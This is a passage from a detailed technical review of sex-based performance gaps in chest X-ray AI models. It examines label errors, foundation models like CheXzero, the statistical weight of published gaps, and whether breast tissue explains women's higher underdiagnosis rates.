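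Part of the disagreement is about what counts as unfair. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues hold that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where prevalence differs, because a sick woman sent home is harmed whatever the statistical reason. Bernhardt and colleagues grant that the cause of the gap may make no clinical difference to the patient, but they reply that it determines the remedy. Changing the threshold or reweighting the data can correct for differences in prevalence, but neither can fix wrong labels.

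*Nature Medicine* published a second critique in 2022, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, by Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues. The original team answered both critiques in a joint reply in the journal that year.

### What resampled test sets changed

A year later, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested the prevalence explanation in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, the journal version of the 2021 preprint with a similar title. They trained one DenseNet-121 on CheXpert and another on MIMIC-CXR, and set each threshold so that the false-positive rate over all patients was 0.20. They then resampled the test sets with replacement so that each racial group had the same weight, a similar age distribution and the same disease prevalence.

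The result is often relevant to race but says little about sex, because the resampling did not balance age or prevalence between men and women. For No Finding, they found:

| Test set | Underdiagnosis, women | Underdiagnosis, men | Sex gap | AUROC, women | AUROC, men | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, original | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.86 | 0.84 | −0.02 |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.86 | 0.84 | −0.02 |
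| CheXpert, original | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| CheXpert, resampled | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.89 | +0.02 |

The 95% intervals for the original MIMIC-CXR underdiagnosis rates were 0.21 to 0.21 for women and 0.19 to 0.20 for men, so the gap is small but unlikely to be sampling noise. Out of 1,000 sick patients of each sex, the model would label about 210 women and 190 men healthy. It was also slightly better at ranking sick patients above healthy ones among women than among men, which suggests that the gap comes from a shift in the scores rather than a poorer reading of women's images.

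Glocker and colleagues write that the disparities reported in 2021 "disappeared" after resampling. That describes the racial gaps on CheXpert, where the underdiagnosis rate for Black patients fell from 0.23 to 0.20. The sex gap on MIMIC-CXR did not change, and they found no sex gap on CheXpert even before resampling. The 2021 study had found more underdiagnosis in women on CheXpert, but it used a different threshold rule and patient sample, so that gap apparently depends on such choices.

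Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other collection. The CheXpert model produced the same rates on MIMIC-CXR as the model trained on that collection, 0.21 for women and 0.19 for men. They took this agreement as a sign that the disparities come from the composition of the test sets. But the same software labeled both collections, and radiologists at two American hospitals could share the same habits. A labeling bias common to both collections would also produce matching rates.

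So the prevalence explanation is plausible for sex but untested. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) argues that different kinds of dataset bias can look identical in the data and still need different remedies. If fewer women than men have a recorded disease, fewer women may have it, or radiologists may record it less often when women do have it. Nobody can tell which from the images and labels alone.

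### A correct model that looks unfair

Bernhardt and colleagues were particularly concerned about test labels that contain the same errors as the training labels, which always happens when one dataset is split randomly. In an invented example, a hospital X-rays 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group are sick. The men's records are all correct, but the radiologist missed the disease in 10 of the 50 sick women and recorded No Finding. One model diagnoses all 200 patients correctly, while another has learned to reproduce the records, including the 10 errors.

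| Model and yardstick | Underdiagnosis, men | Underdiagnosis, women | False alarms, men | False alarms, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model, judged by the records | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10/60 = 0.17 |
| Correct model, judged by the truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying model, judged by the records | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying model, judged by the truth | 0 | 10/50 = 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The correct model is 100% accurate for men and 90% for women when scored against the records, and the copying model is 100% accurate for both. An auditor with only the records would reject the correct model and approve the copying model, whose errors send 10 sick women home.

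The example supports the critique but does not explain the 2021 study's findings. In the example, the correct model appears to raise too many alarms about women, whereas the 2021 models raised fewer false alarms about women and missed more of their recorded disease, at least on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. A correct model would appear to underdiagnose women only if the records had the opposite error and listed healthy women as sick. If they listed 10 of the 50 healthy women as diseased, the correct model would clear those 10, and its apparent underdiagnosis rate for women would be 10/60.

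Disease that radiologists overlook in women can still cause the 2021 pattern in a different way. The copying model was assumed to predict exactly which 10 women the radiologist would miss. Suppose instead that radiologists overlook 20% of women's disease at random, so nothing in the image predicts the omission. If 60% of patients of either sex with a certain faint shadow have disease, the records will show disease in 60% of the men with that shadow but only 48% of the women (0.60 × 0.80). A model that can distinguish the sexes learns both figures. At a threshold of 50%, it flags the men and clears the women, including those whose disease is recorded. This would be real underdiagnosis, and it would appear even in a test against the flawed records.

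Bernhardt and colleagues also raised a logical difficulty. Reading a measured gap as underdiagnosis assumes that the test labels are mostly right. The training labels come from the same source, so they must be mostly right too, and then the model cannot have learned its bias from them. The faint shadow example partly answers this, because labels with enough errors to bias a model can still be accurate enough to reveal the bias. Even a model trained on flawless labels can miss more disease in one sex for other reasons, such as using the same decision threshold for both sexes.

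### Adding label errors on purpose

In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) tested whether one-sided label errors harm the mislabeled group. They relabeled a random 25% of the sick women in the training data as healthy, then trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals. All twenty were tested on original labels. They repeated the experiment with other groups and other kinds of medical images.

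Their prediction was that the damage would depend on how easily a model can recognise the group. The probability of a positive label $y$ for an image $x$ is a mixture over the groups $a$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_a p(y\mid x,a)\,p(a\mid x)$$

If the image reveals the patient's sex, $p(a\mid x)$ is close to 1 for one sex and 0 for the other. The model can then learn separate labeling rules for women and men, and errors in women's labels affect only women. If the image does not reveal sex, the model applies the same blend of the two rules to every patient. The errors then have a smaller effect on each patient but affect both sexes, and a comparison between the sexes will not detect them.

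Chest X-rays are close to the first extreme. Networks trained to predict sex reached an AUROC of 0.980 on CheXpert and 0.986 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.642 on a set of retinal photographs. As predicted, the false labels caused no significant loss of accuracy where the group was hard to recognise. The mislabelled group lost more accuracy as recognition became easier. On MIMIC-CXR, men's accuracy also fell significantly. Jones and colleagues believe that the model had learned separate rules for the two sexes, which left fewer images to learn each from. The article shows the size of the losses only in a plot. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) presents the same results and explanation.

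The experiment shows that label bias against women would carry over into a chest X-ray classifier, but it did not test whether the public collections contain such a bias. Jones and colleagues treated the original labels as correct for the test, and they expect any bias already in them to be smaller than the 25% they added.

### Checking the labels against the reports

A wrong No Finding label can come from the radiologist or from the labeling software. In the article that also compared fairness training methods, Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2021 study, checked the software. They picked 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the CheXpert labeller had marked No Finding, about 200 from each sex in each of three ethnic groups. A radiologist read the text of each report, without the image or other patient information, and judged whether the text supported that label.

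The label was right for 64.1% of the reports, so more than a third of these supposedly healthy patients had a report that described some abnormality. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex, ethnicity or the combination of the two, but it did differ by age, and was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (Santomartino et al., 2024) compared four labeling tools with the judgment of three radiologists, using 692 MIMIC-CXR reports balanced by age, sex and race, and a second collection from Indiana University. It also found a bias by age, according to EMJ's *Study Finds Age-Related Bias in NLP Tools for Chest X-ray Annotation*.

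Zhang's check used about 600 reports per sex, so the margin of error on the difference between women and men is roughly five percentage points. The software could therefore be a few points less accurate for one sex without the check detecting it. The check also covered only reports that the software had marked No Finding, whereas the underdiagnosis rate is calculated over patients with a recorded disease. If the software wrongly recorded disease in healthy women more often than in healthy men, a correct model would seem to underdiagnose women, and the check would not detect those labeling errors.

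The check's main limitation is that it tested the software, not the radiologists who wrote the reports. If a radiologist missed a tumor and wrote that the lungs were clear, the check would have counted the label No Finding as correct because it matched the report. Zhang and colleagues note that better software would fix only the errors made in reading reports, and that radiologists could introduce further bias when they interpret images and write them up.

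There is little evidence about the radiologists themselves. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) examined radiologists' uncertainty on CheXpert, found that no group was disproportionately affected, and concluded that label noise is probably not a major cause of bias. But a radiologist who overlooks a disease is not uncertain about it, so this measure would not catch missed diagnoses, which matter most here.

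Zhang and colleagues also ran a check that does not depend on the reports. They linked the images to hospital records and asked whether patients with the same predicted probability of No Finding had the same chance of surviving their stay and of leaving hospital early. If radiologists overlooked more disease in women, women whom the model considered healthy might fare worse than men with the same score. Zhang and colleagues describe differences by age and ethnicity but mention none by sex. That is mildly reassuring, but survival and length of stay also depend on many things that a chest X-ray cannot show.

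## Sex gaps in large pretrained models, compared with radiologists

If wrong labels cause sex gaps, a model trained without disease labels might have smaller ones. Since 2022, researchers have built such models by training on the text of radiology reports. In several tests, these models still missed more disease in women than in men, and in one comparison their sex gaps were larger than those of three radiologists. But many of the published gaps come from small numbers of sick patients. In the one large test with AUROC listed by sex, the AUROC gaps were at most 0.02, although one gap at the threshold in use reached 0.09.

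### Diagnosis without disease labels

A foundation model is a large network trained on a large, varied dataset so that other teams can adapt it to many tasks. For chest X-rays, the reusable part is the image encoder, which turns an image into a list of features. To detect pneumonia, a team can freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, and train only a small classifier on the features.

Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies*, did without the classifier as well. Their model, CheXzero, has an image encoder and a text encoder, which both started from the weights of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on ordinary images and their captions. The team then trained them on 377,110 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, each paired with the summary section of its report.

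Training used batches of 64 pairs. Write $v_i$ for the features of image $i$, $u_i$ for those of its report, and $\text{sim}$ for their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The usual loss for a batch of $N$ pairs is

$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{i}\left[\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(v_i,u_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{\text{sim}(v_i,u_j)/T}}+\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(u_i,v_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{\text{sim}(u_i,v_j)/T}}\right]$$

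where $T$ is a scaling constant. The loss is low when each image resembles its own report more than the other 63 reports, and each report resembles its own image more than the other 63 images.

To get a diagnosis, the user writes two short texts, such as "consolidation" and "no consolidation", and compares the image with both. If $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the two similarity scores, the probability of consolidation is

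$$p=\frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+}+e^{s_-}}$$

CheXzero does zero-shot classification, meaning it has had no labeled examples of the diseases it classifies. On five diseases in the CheXpert test set, it did about as well as three radiologists. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect agreement with the reference diagnosis, 0 for chance) averaged 0.523, against 0.530 for the radiologists.

The probabilities can be nearly meaningless. For example, without rescaling, similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 give $p=0.51$. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) found that CheXzero and two similar models gave almost every image a probability near 0.5. Results therefore depend heavily on the threshold, and Tiu and colleagues needed labeled validation images to set it.

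Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, explain that one might expect less bias from such a model because it trains without disease labels and so has less opportunity to inherit the biases of human labeling. This argument is only partly convincing, because CheXzero avoids the mistakes of labeling software but still learns from reports by the same radiologists. If they overlook a faint shadow more often in women, the model will train on women's images that show the shadow, paired with reports that describe clear lungs. The reports also contain information about sex. A version of CheXzero trained on full reports could tell men from women with an AUROC of 0.936 when given the texts "the patient's sex is male" and "the patient's sex is female".

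### CheXzero and three radiologists on the same images

Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero on the MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH, PadChest and VinDr-CXR datasets. VinDr-CXR is a set of 5,323 images from two hospitals in Vietnam. For each finding, they used Youden's J to set one threshold for all patients, then compared the share of sick patients the model missed in each group.

The comparison with radiologists used the 666 images of the CheXpert test set. Five radiologists had supplied the reference diagnoses, and three others had read the same images. CheXzero performed as well as the three readers or better, with an AUROC of 0.917 for enlarged cardiomediastinum, 0.938 for pleural effusion and 0.919 for lung opacity. But its gaps in missed disease were significantly larger than the readers' for all three findings. The difference in sex gaps for enlarged cardiomediastinum had a P-value of $1.3\times10^{-131}$.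 The article shows the size of the gaps only in a plot. The team got a similar result on VinDr-CXR.

A P-value that small cannot sensibly come from 666 images. The test apparently treated each of 1,000 bootstrap resamples as a new group of patients. If so, drawing more resamples would shrink the P-value without adding evidence. The real uncertainty is large. If 120 of the images showed a finding, 70 from men and 50 from women, and sensitivity was about 0.80, the margin of error on the sex gap in sensitivity would be about ±15 percentage points.

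The radiologists and the model may also have worked at different thresholds. A low enough threshold will catch nearly all the disease in both sexes, so any sensitivity gap will be small, but it will also produce more false positives. A fair comparison would first match the false-positive rates.

The test set has one advantage over those in the underdiagnosis dispute. Radiologists made its reference diagnoses from the images, so mistakes by labeling software cannot explain the gap. But if radiologists in general overlook something in women, the reference will contain the same error, and the three readers will look fairer than they are. In the article's 2024 preprint, *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, the team noted that radiologists also showed biases between patient groups.

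The largest gaps involve age. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate at which CheXzero labeled sick women healthy differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. The model also labeled sick women healthy more often than sick men, but the article shows that difference only in a plot, without giving the number. Groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, as in the 2021 underdiagnosis study, and using the same threshold for every group could produce that pattern here as well. The group sizes in the article match those of the whole MIMIC-CXR collection, so these results may include images CheXzero was trained on.

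Yang and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether training without labels helps. They compared CheXzero with a DenseNet trained on disease labels. The two models had almost the same AUROC for No Finding on MIMIC-CXR (0.85 for CheXzero and 0.84 for the DenseNet). CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR, but the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps on the other four collections, which came from other hospitals.

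Adding the patient's sex or another attribute to the text ("the female patient has pneumonia") reduced disparities for lung opacity and No Finding but not for pneumonia.

### Forty-eight findings in PadChest

Physicians labeled 39,053 of the PadChest images by hand, for many more findings than the American collections cover. Yang and colleagues selected the 48 findings that had more than 100 cases and on which CheXzero reached an AUROC of at least 0.7. For 31 of them, the rate of missed disease differed between the sexes by more than 5 percentage points. The largest gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules. The article's text does not specify which sex had the higher rate.

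Only 102 cases had multiple nodules. If half of those cases were in women and the model caught about half of all cases, the margin of error on the gap would be about ±19 points, so the true gap could be from 5 to 43 points. An interval as narrow as the published one, 22.5 to 26.0, would require more than 6,000 cases in each sex.

Noise could also explain many of the 31 gaps. If the model caught 75% of cases in both sexes, a finding with 150 cases, split evenly between the sexes, would still show a gap above 5 points about half the time. With 500 cases, it would do so about one time in five. The largest gap is less surprising than it looks because it is the largest of 48. If every finding had about 100 cases and no true gap, the largest measured gap would typically be around 21 points. The more common findings have many more cases than that, so chance probably does not explain all 31 gaps.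 But the count is weak evidence of how many findings have a gap that would recur in new patients.

By the same measure, age gaps exceeded 20 points in 45 of the 48 findings. These gaps are harder to attribute to chance, although comparing patients aged 18 to 40 with those over 80 must sometimes involve very few cases. The age gap for tracheostomy tubes was 100 points.

CheXzero's features also reveal the patient's sex. On 480 MIMIC-CXR images, a logistic regression on the frozen features predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.92 (95% interval 0.91 to 0.93). Three radiologists who saw only the images also predicted sex fairly well, but did much worse on age and race. Sourget and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.75 from CheXzero with a similar linear method, but 0.93 with a small neural network. How much sex information a study finds in the features therefore depends partly on the images and on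 the method used to read the features.

### An earlier foundation model and its baseline

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports error rates and AUROCs by sex for a model that, unlike CheXzero, learned from disease labels. Its developers trained it on photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States, using normal and abnormal labels extracted from reports. Outsiders could send it images and get features back but could not change the encoder.

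The study used 127,118 CheXpert images from 42,884 patients, with 38,240 images reserved for testing. Glocker and colleagues trained three classifiers on the frozen features: one with a single layer, one with three hidden layers, and one with five. The baseline was the CheXpert-trained DenseNet-121 from their study of resampled test sets.

They first looked at the features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which features vary most. Men and women differed significantly along all four leading directions in the foundation model (P ≤ 0.0013), but along none in the baseline. The foundation model's first three directions also separated patients with pleural effusion from those with No Finding, so sex and disease were partly mixed in its features.

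The effect on performance varied by label. The table gives the sex gaps in AUROC and in Youden's J at a shared threshold with an overall false-positive rate of 0.20. The ranges cover the three classifiers.

| Label | AUROC gap, baseline | AUROC gap, foundation model | Gap in J, baseline | Gap in J, foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.08 to +0.09 |
| Pleural effusion | −0.01 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
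| Cardiomegaly | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 to +0.03 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.00 | −0.01 to +0.01 | −0.03 | 0.00 to +0.03 |

The sex gap in J is large only for No Finding. With the single-layer classifier, J was 0.55 for women (95% interval 0.54 to 0.56) and 0.63 for men (0.61 to 0.64). Glocker and colleagues describe this result as a drop of 6.8 to 7.8% for women, relative to each model's average over all sex and race groups. With the baseline, women were already about 3% below its average.

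The drop reflects more false alarms among healthy women, not more missed disease. With three hidden layers, the classifier wrongly labeled 20% of sick patients healthy in both sexes, but it correctly labeled 83% of healthy men and only 74% of healthy women. A separate threshold for women would not solve this, because a threshold that cleared more healthy women would also clear more sick ones, and women would then have more missed disease than men. The AUROC gap of 0.02 understates the problem because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no hospital would use.

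The same classifier did miss a larger share of pneumothorax cases in women than in men. It caught 64% of cases in women and 72% in men, whereas the baseline caught 77% and 78%. Part of the gap between women and men comes from using the same threshold for both, since women also had fewer false alarms (18%, against 22% for men).

The foundation model's largest drop in performance was on cardiomegaly, and it affected both sexes. J fell from 0.56 with the baseline to about 0.44 in women, and from 0.58 to about 0.47 in men. These drops are far larger than any sex gap in the table. However, the baseline had an advantage because its whole network was trained on CheXpert, while the foundation model's encoder stayed frozen. Glocker and colleagues suggest that freezing may explain part of the disparities, because a classifier trained on features that separate men from women can learn different rules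 for each sex but cannot change the features.

### Newer models and ways of adapting them

In a later study, Sourget and colleagues ran six CLIP-based models on 8,950 MIMIC-CXR test images without further training. Average AUROC over six diseases ranged from 0.54 for CXR-CLIP, barely better than chance, to 0.83 for MedCLIP. Performance varied with age. The sex gaps in AUROC seemed smaller, but the article shows them only in plots. A small neural network could predict sex from the features of all six models, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.97. Five of the six detected pneumothorax better when the image showed a chest drain, by a measure based on precision and sensitivity.

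In *AdFair-CLIP*, Yi, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report sex gaps for CLIP-type models that they trained in the standard way and with adversarial debiasing, which penalises the encoders when a second network can predict the patient's sex from the features they produce. The gaps below are absolute differences between the AUROCs for men and women, so they don't show which sex had the higher AUROC.

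| Training and adaptation | AUROC gap, standard | AUROC gap, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert images and reports, no disease labels | 0.044 | 0.023 |
| The same, plus a classifier trained on 10% of CheXpert labels | 0.027 | 0.019 |
| MIMIC-CXR images and reports, plus the same kind of classifier | 0.048 | 0.033 |

The test set had 450 images, with 45 cases of each disease per sex. At an AUROC of about 0.84, the margin of error on the gap for one disease is roughly ±0.11, and chance alone would produce an average absolute gap of about 0.04. The table is therefore compatible with no sex gap under either kind of training.

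If frozen features were the main problem, retraining the encoder should help. Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*, using a subset of the NIH images balanced by sex, age and disease. Retraining the whole encoder generally reduced disparities in one model, GLoRIA, and increased them in the others. After retraining, the F1 gap between the sexes was 2.5 percentage points for GLoRIA and 12.6 for the most accurate model, a version of MedCLIP. That version scored 71.1% for men under 60 and 52.0% for women under 60. But the test set had only about 240 images, with about ten women under 60 per disease, so the ranking of the models could easily change in another sample.

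*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much larger test. It used Rad-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays without reports, and kept it frozen. It compared three ways of predicting eight labels on MIMIC-CXR from the encoder's features: a single layer on the final features, a small neural network on the same features, and attention pooling, which combines features from four depths of the encoder and learns which parts of the image to weight for each label.

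Attention pooling gave the best AUROC on every label. For pneumonia, it reached 0.855, against 0.812 for the small network and 0.791 for the single layer. The choice of method had no consistent effect on the gaps between groups, since some grew and others shrank. The most extreme gaps were by race and X-ray angle. The article plots the sex gaps as deviations from the overall AUROC but doesn't list their values. Sex remained almost perfectly predictable under all three methods, with AUROCs from 0.989 to 0.999, and stronger encoding of an attribute was not associated with larger gaps.

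The choice of patients for this last stage of training may matter more for some encoders than for others. In *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model*, Singla, Koos and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on frozen features from CheXpert images of men, of women or of both. With DINOv2, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, the choice made no significant difference for either sex. With two of the three X-ray encoders, it made a significant difference for women but not for men. Each test compared 200 bootstrap scores from single models, so significance is weak evidence about whether the effect would recur.

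General-purpose chatbots that accept images can also answer questions about chest X-rays. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports results by sex on 1,380 CheXpert questions. Qwen3-VL answered 61.7% correctly for women and 61.4% for men. Gemma-4-26B answered 66.6% correctly for men (95% interval 63.5 to 69.8%), and its interval for women was 66.7 to 74.1%. This suggests that Gemma was about four percentage points more accurate for women, but the margin of error on that difference is about five points.

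## Does breast tissue cause the gap? A test by cropping

Breast tissue absorbs X-rays, so a chest X-ray may show a woman's lungs less clearly than a man's. If that caused the sex gap, neither a better training mix nor cleaner labels could close it. In 2023 Weng and colleagues cropped the breasts out of the images, and the gap remained. They also found that the gap for pneumothorax favored men in one image collection and women in another, which anatomy alone is unlikely to explain. Cropping tests only part of the hypothesis, so breast tissue could still contribute to some gaps.

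### Why breasts might matter

In the 2020 experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues, the pneumothorax classifier trained only on women was the best one for women and the worst one for men, yet it still did better on men. To explain this, Ganz, Holm and Feragen (2021) suggested in *Assessing Bias in Medical AI* that breasts cover the organs in the image and reduce its contrast.

They therefore treated the gap as a biological difference and asked whether it was unfair at all. One could call it bad luck that pneumothorax is harder to see in women, or argue that society should spend more on diagnostic tools for women, such as other kinds of imaging. Both responses assume that the cause is anatomical. If the gap comes from how a hospital collected or labeled its images, the remedy is better data.

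It is physically plausible that breast tissue makes disease harder to see on a chest X-ray. Tissue of thickness $t$ lets through a fraction $e^{-\mu t}$ of the X-rays, where $\mu$ is roughly 0.2 per centimetre for soft tissue at the energies used for chest X-rays, so three extra centimetres let through about 55%. This loss dims healthy and diseased lung by the same factor, so it does not by itself hide the difference between them. But fewer X-rays make a grainier image. Relative noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number detected, so it would rise by about 35%. Tissue also scatters X-rays, which lowers contrast.

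Radiologists have long known that breast tissue can change how the lungs look on an X-ray. In 1958, an Australasian journal published an article on eliminating "confusing breast shadows". Radiology Masterclass' teaching page *Normal chest X-ray* warns that breast tissue can make the lower lungs look denser than the upper ones, and tells readers not to mistake this for consolidation. After a mastectomy, the lung on the side of the removed breast looks more transparent because less tissue lies over it, according to teaching material from the European Society of Radiology.

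The size of the effect should depend on the disease. Consolidation appears as a pale area that can resemble a breast shadow. A pneumothorax appears as a dark area without blood vessels, and when the patient is upright, the air usually rises to the top of the chest, above the breasts. Breast tissue should therefore matter relatively little for pneumothorax, the disease that prompted the hypothesis, at least in patients who can sit or stand.

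### One image per patient

Weng's team first changed the usual way of drawing images from the collections. Patients had from 1 to 184 frontal images each in the NIH collection and from 1 to 89 in CheXpert. More than half of the patients with disease had over five images, compared with fewer than a quarter of the controls. A patient with 184 images counts as much as 184 patients with one image each, so the results can depend on whether that patient is in the training set or the test set.

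Lotfinia and colleagues measured how often tests find false differences between groups when repeated images of the same patient are treated as independent. They shuffled patients' recorded race at random, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance, and tested for differences at the 5% significance level. When they treated every image as independent, 52% of the tests for false-positive rate and 13% of those for AUROC were significant. When they resampled whole patients instead, the figures were 5% and 6%. Comparisons by sex face the same problem. In the official NIH test set, 25,596 images come from only 2,797 patients.

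Weng and colleagues used one image per patient, choosing one labeled positive for the disease under study if the patient had any. They preferred positive images because of a known weakness in text mining, which can label a report No Finding when it reads "no change from previous," even if the previous X-ray showed disease.

Suppose a patient has ten X-rays, all showing a pneumothorax, but only four of the reports name it, while the other six say only that nothing has changed. An image drawn at random will have a false negative label 60% of the time, whereas Weng's rule will always select one of the four labelled correctly. But the rule is more vulnerable to false positives, because a single one is enough to make a healthy patient count as a case. If the software had a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a disease for each image, independently, a healthy patient with 50 images would have a 40%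 chance of entering the data as sick.

The team compared its rule with two alternatives: one random image per patient, and all images, as in the 2020 experiment. AUROC was consistently and considerably higher with the rule than with random single images, especially on the NIH collection. Both methods use one image per patient, so repeated images cannot explain the improvement. Weng and colleagues took this as evidence that many No Finding labels are wrong. Labeling sick patients as healthy makes training less effective, and in testing it causes correct detections of disease to be counted as errors.

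The improvement may have another cause. Under the rule, negative examples come only from patients who were never labeled positive for the disease. A random draw also includes patients X-rayed shortly before or after an episode, whose images may show early disease or signs of treatment. These patients are harder to tell from current cases even if every label is correct.

For pneumonia only, Weng's team also used one sampling method for training and another for testing. Results on CheXpert were fairly stable, but results on the NIH images dropped when the test set included all images. At least part of the problem is therefore in the NIH test data, though the comparison can't distinguish wrong labels from harder patients. Zhang and colleagues' check of MIMIC-CXR reports gives more direct evidence of label errors, but for a different collection. Weng's team did not estimate label error rates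 separately for men and women, so its comparison doesn't show whether label errors contribute to the sex gap.

### The gap in two collections

For the main experiment, Weng and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, separately for each disease. They split the patients ten times into 60% for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing. The training sets contained 0, 50 or 100% women, and every test set had equal numbers of men and women. The share of sick patients could differ between the sexes, as it does in the hospitals. The main comparison covered six diseases labelled in both the NIH collection and CheXpert.

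On the NIH images, the classifiers had a higher AUROC for pneumothorax in men than in women at all three training mixes. On CheXpert, the AUROC was higher in women. The article shows the AUROCs only in plots, so it gives no exact values for the gaps. If the training mix were the only cause, the classifiers would do better on whichever sex supplied the training data, and the curves for men and women would cross. They did not cross in most combinations of disease and dataset.

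The three NIH results are not fully independent, because the team tested all three training mixes on the same patients in each split and drew all ten splits from the same collection. If the women with pneumothorax at the NIH hospital happened to be unusually hard cases, the gap would appear with every mix. The 2020 experiment cannot rule this out, because it also found the pneumothorax gap in NIH images.

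The team then cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap did not close. The article's text does not specify which diseases this test covered. *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging* (Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez, 2025), a tutorial co-taught by one of Weng's co-authors, presents it as a test of the NIH pneumothorax gap and reports that the classifier still performed better on men than on women after cropping.

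The last experiment tested classifiers trained on balanced sets from either collection for pneumothorax on both. Large sex gaps appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever collection the classifier had trained on. The same trained network could therefore have a large gap at one hospital and a small one at the other. This difference is hard to explain by what the network learned about women's anatomy in training, and it points to the NIH patients, images or labels used in the test.

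### How far the evidence reaches

Women at both hospitals have breast tissue, so if it were the main cause of the pneumothorax gap, the gap should favor men in both collections, though perhaps by different amounts. For example, worse image quality at the NIH hospital could make breast shadows interfere more with classification there. That would explain a large gap on the NIH images and a small one on CheXpert, but not why women did better on CheXpert.

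However, the reversal does not show that breast tissue has no effect. Write the sex gap in collection $d$ as

$$G_d = B_d + O_d$$

where $B_d$ is the part due to breast tissue, which should be zero or positive, and $O_d$ is the part due to everything else. A negative gap on CheXpert means that $O_d$ is negative there and larger in size than $B_d$. These invented numbers would produce a reversal even though breast tissue hurts women equally in both places:

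| Collection | Breast tissue | Other causes | Sex gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| CheXpert | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

The reversal therefore proves that the gap has another cause, which outweighs breast tissue on CheXpert. Breast tissue could still have an effect of any size on the NIH images, where the two causes could add up.

Cropping the images to their upper three fifths tests the effect of breast tissue more directly. If men had an advantage only because the lower part of their images was clearer, cropping would have removed it. This is a reasonable test for pneumothorax, because the upper three fifths contain much of the evidence in upright patients. The pneumothorax gap remained after cropping, so it did not depend on breast shadows in the lower part of the image.

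The test is less informative about diseases that appear low in the chest. Cropping removes the lung bases, where fluid collects and where breast shadows are most likely to obscure disease or be mistaken for it. For instance, breast tissue could cause the entire gap in recognising consolidation at the lung bases, but the test couldn't show this because a cropped image would contain neither the consolidation nor the shadow. Any gap that remained after cropping would have to come from cases visible higher in the chest.

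Cropping also cannot change how the hospital took the X-ray. Chest X-ray machines with automatic exposure control typically have three radiation sensors (left, right and centre) and end the exposure when the signal reaches a preset level (Radiopaedia, *Automatic exposure control*). Breast tissue in front of an active sensor would lengthen the exposure, which would partly compensate for the tissue but also change the brightness of the upper lungs. That change would remain in the cropped image, as would other anatomical differences, such as lung size and the amount of fat on the upper chest. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), Olesen, Weng and colleagues wrote that the 2023 study had dismissed breast shadows but left the role of other biological sex differences uncertain.

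Results from other hospitals give little support to the idea that breast tissue generally makes women's X-rays harder to classify. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant sex gap in AUROC on the Vietnamese collection, VinDr-CXR. On PadChest, the cardiomegaly gaps favored women, even though breast tissue often covers part of the heart. Their tests could have missed small gaps, so breast tissue may still have a modest effect.

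The question is still open for pneumonia. Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, found a sex gap in a classifier trained on the RSNA set, with heat maps that fell less on the lungs in women's images. They list breast shadows among several possible explanations they did not test, and say that doing so would require masking regions of the image or normalising its brightness. Researchers could also compare each patient's two lungs in women who have had one breast removed, but the RSNA set does not record mastectomies, implants or breast reductions.

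Weng and colleagues concluded that unknown factors specific to each collection caused the gaps, and suggested differences between patients, label errors and recording quality as possible factors. A year later, Olesen and colleagues used the same sampling rule and attributed much of the pneumothorax gap to chest drains.

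## Chest drains and ECG wires as a hidden cause

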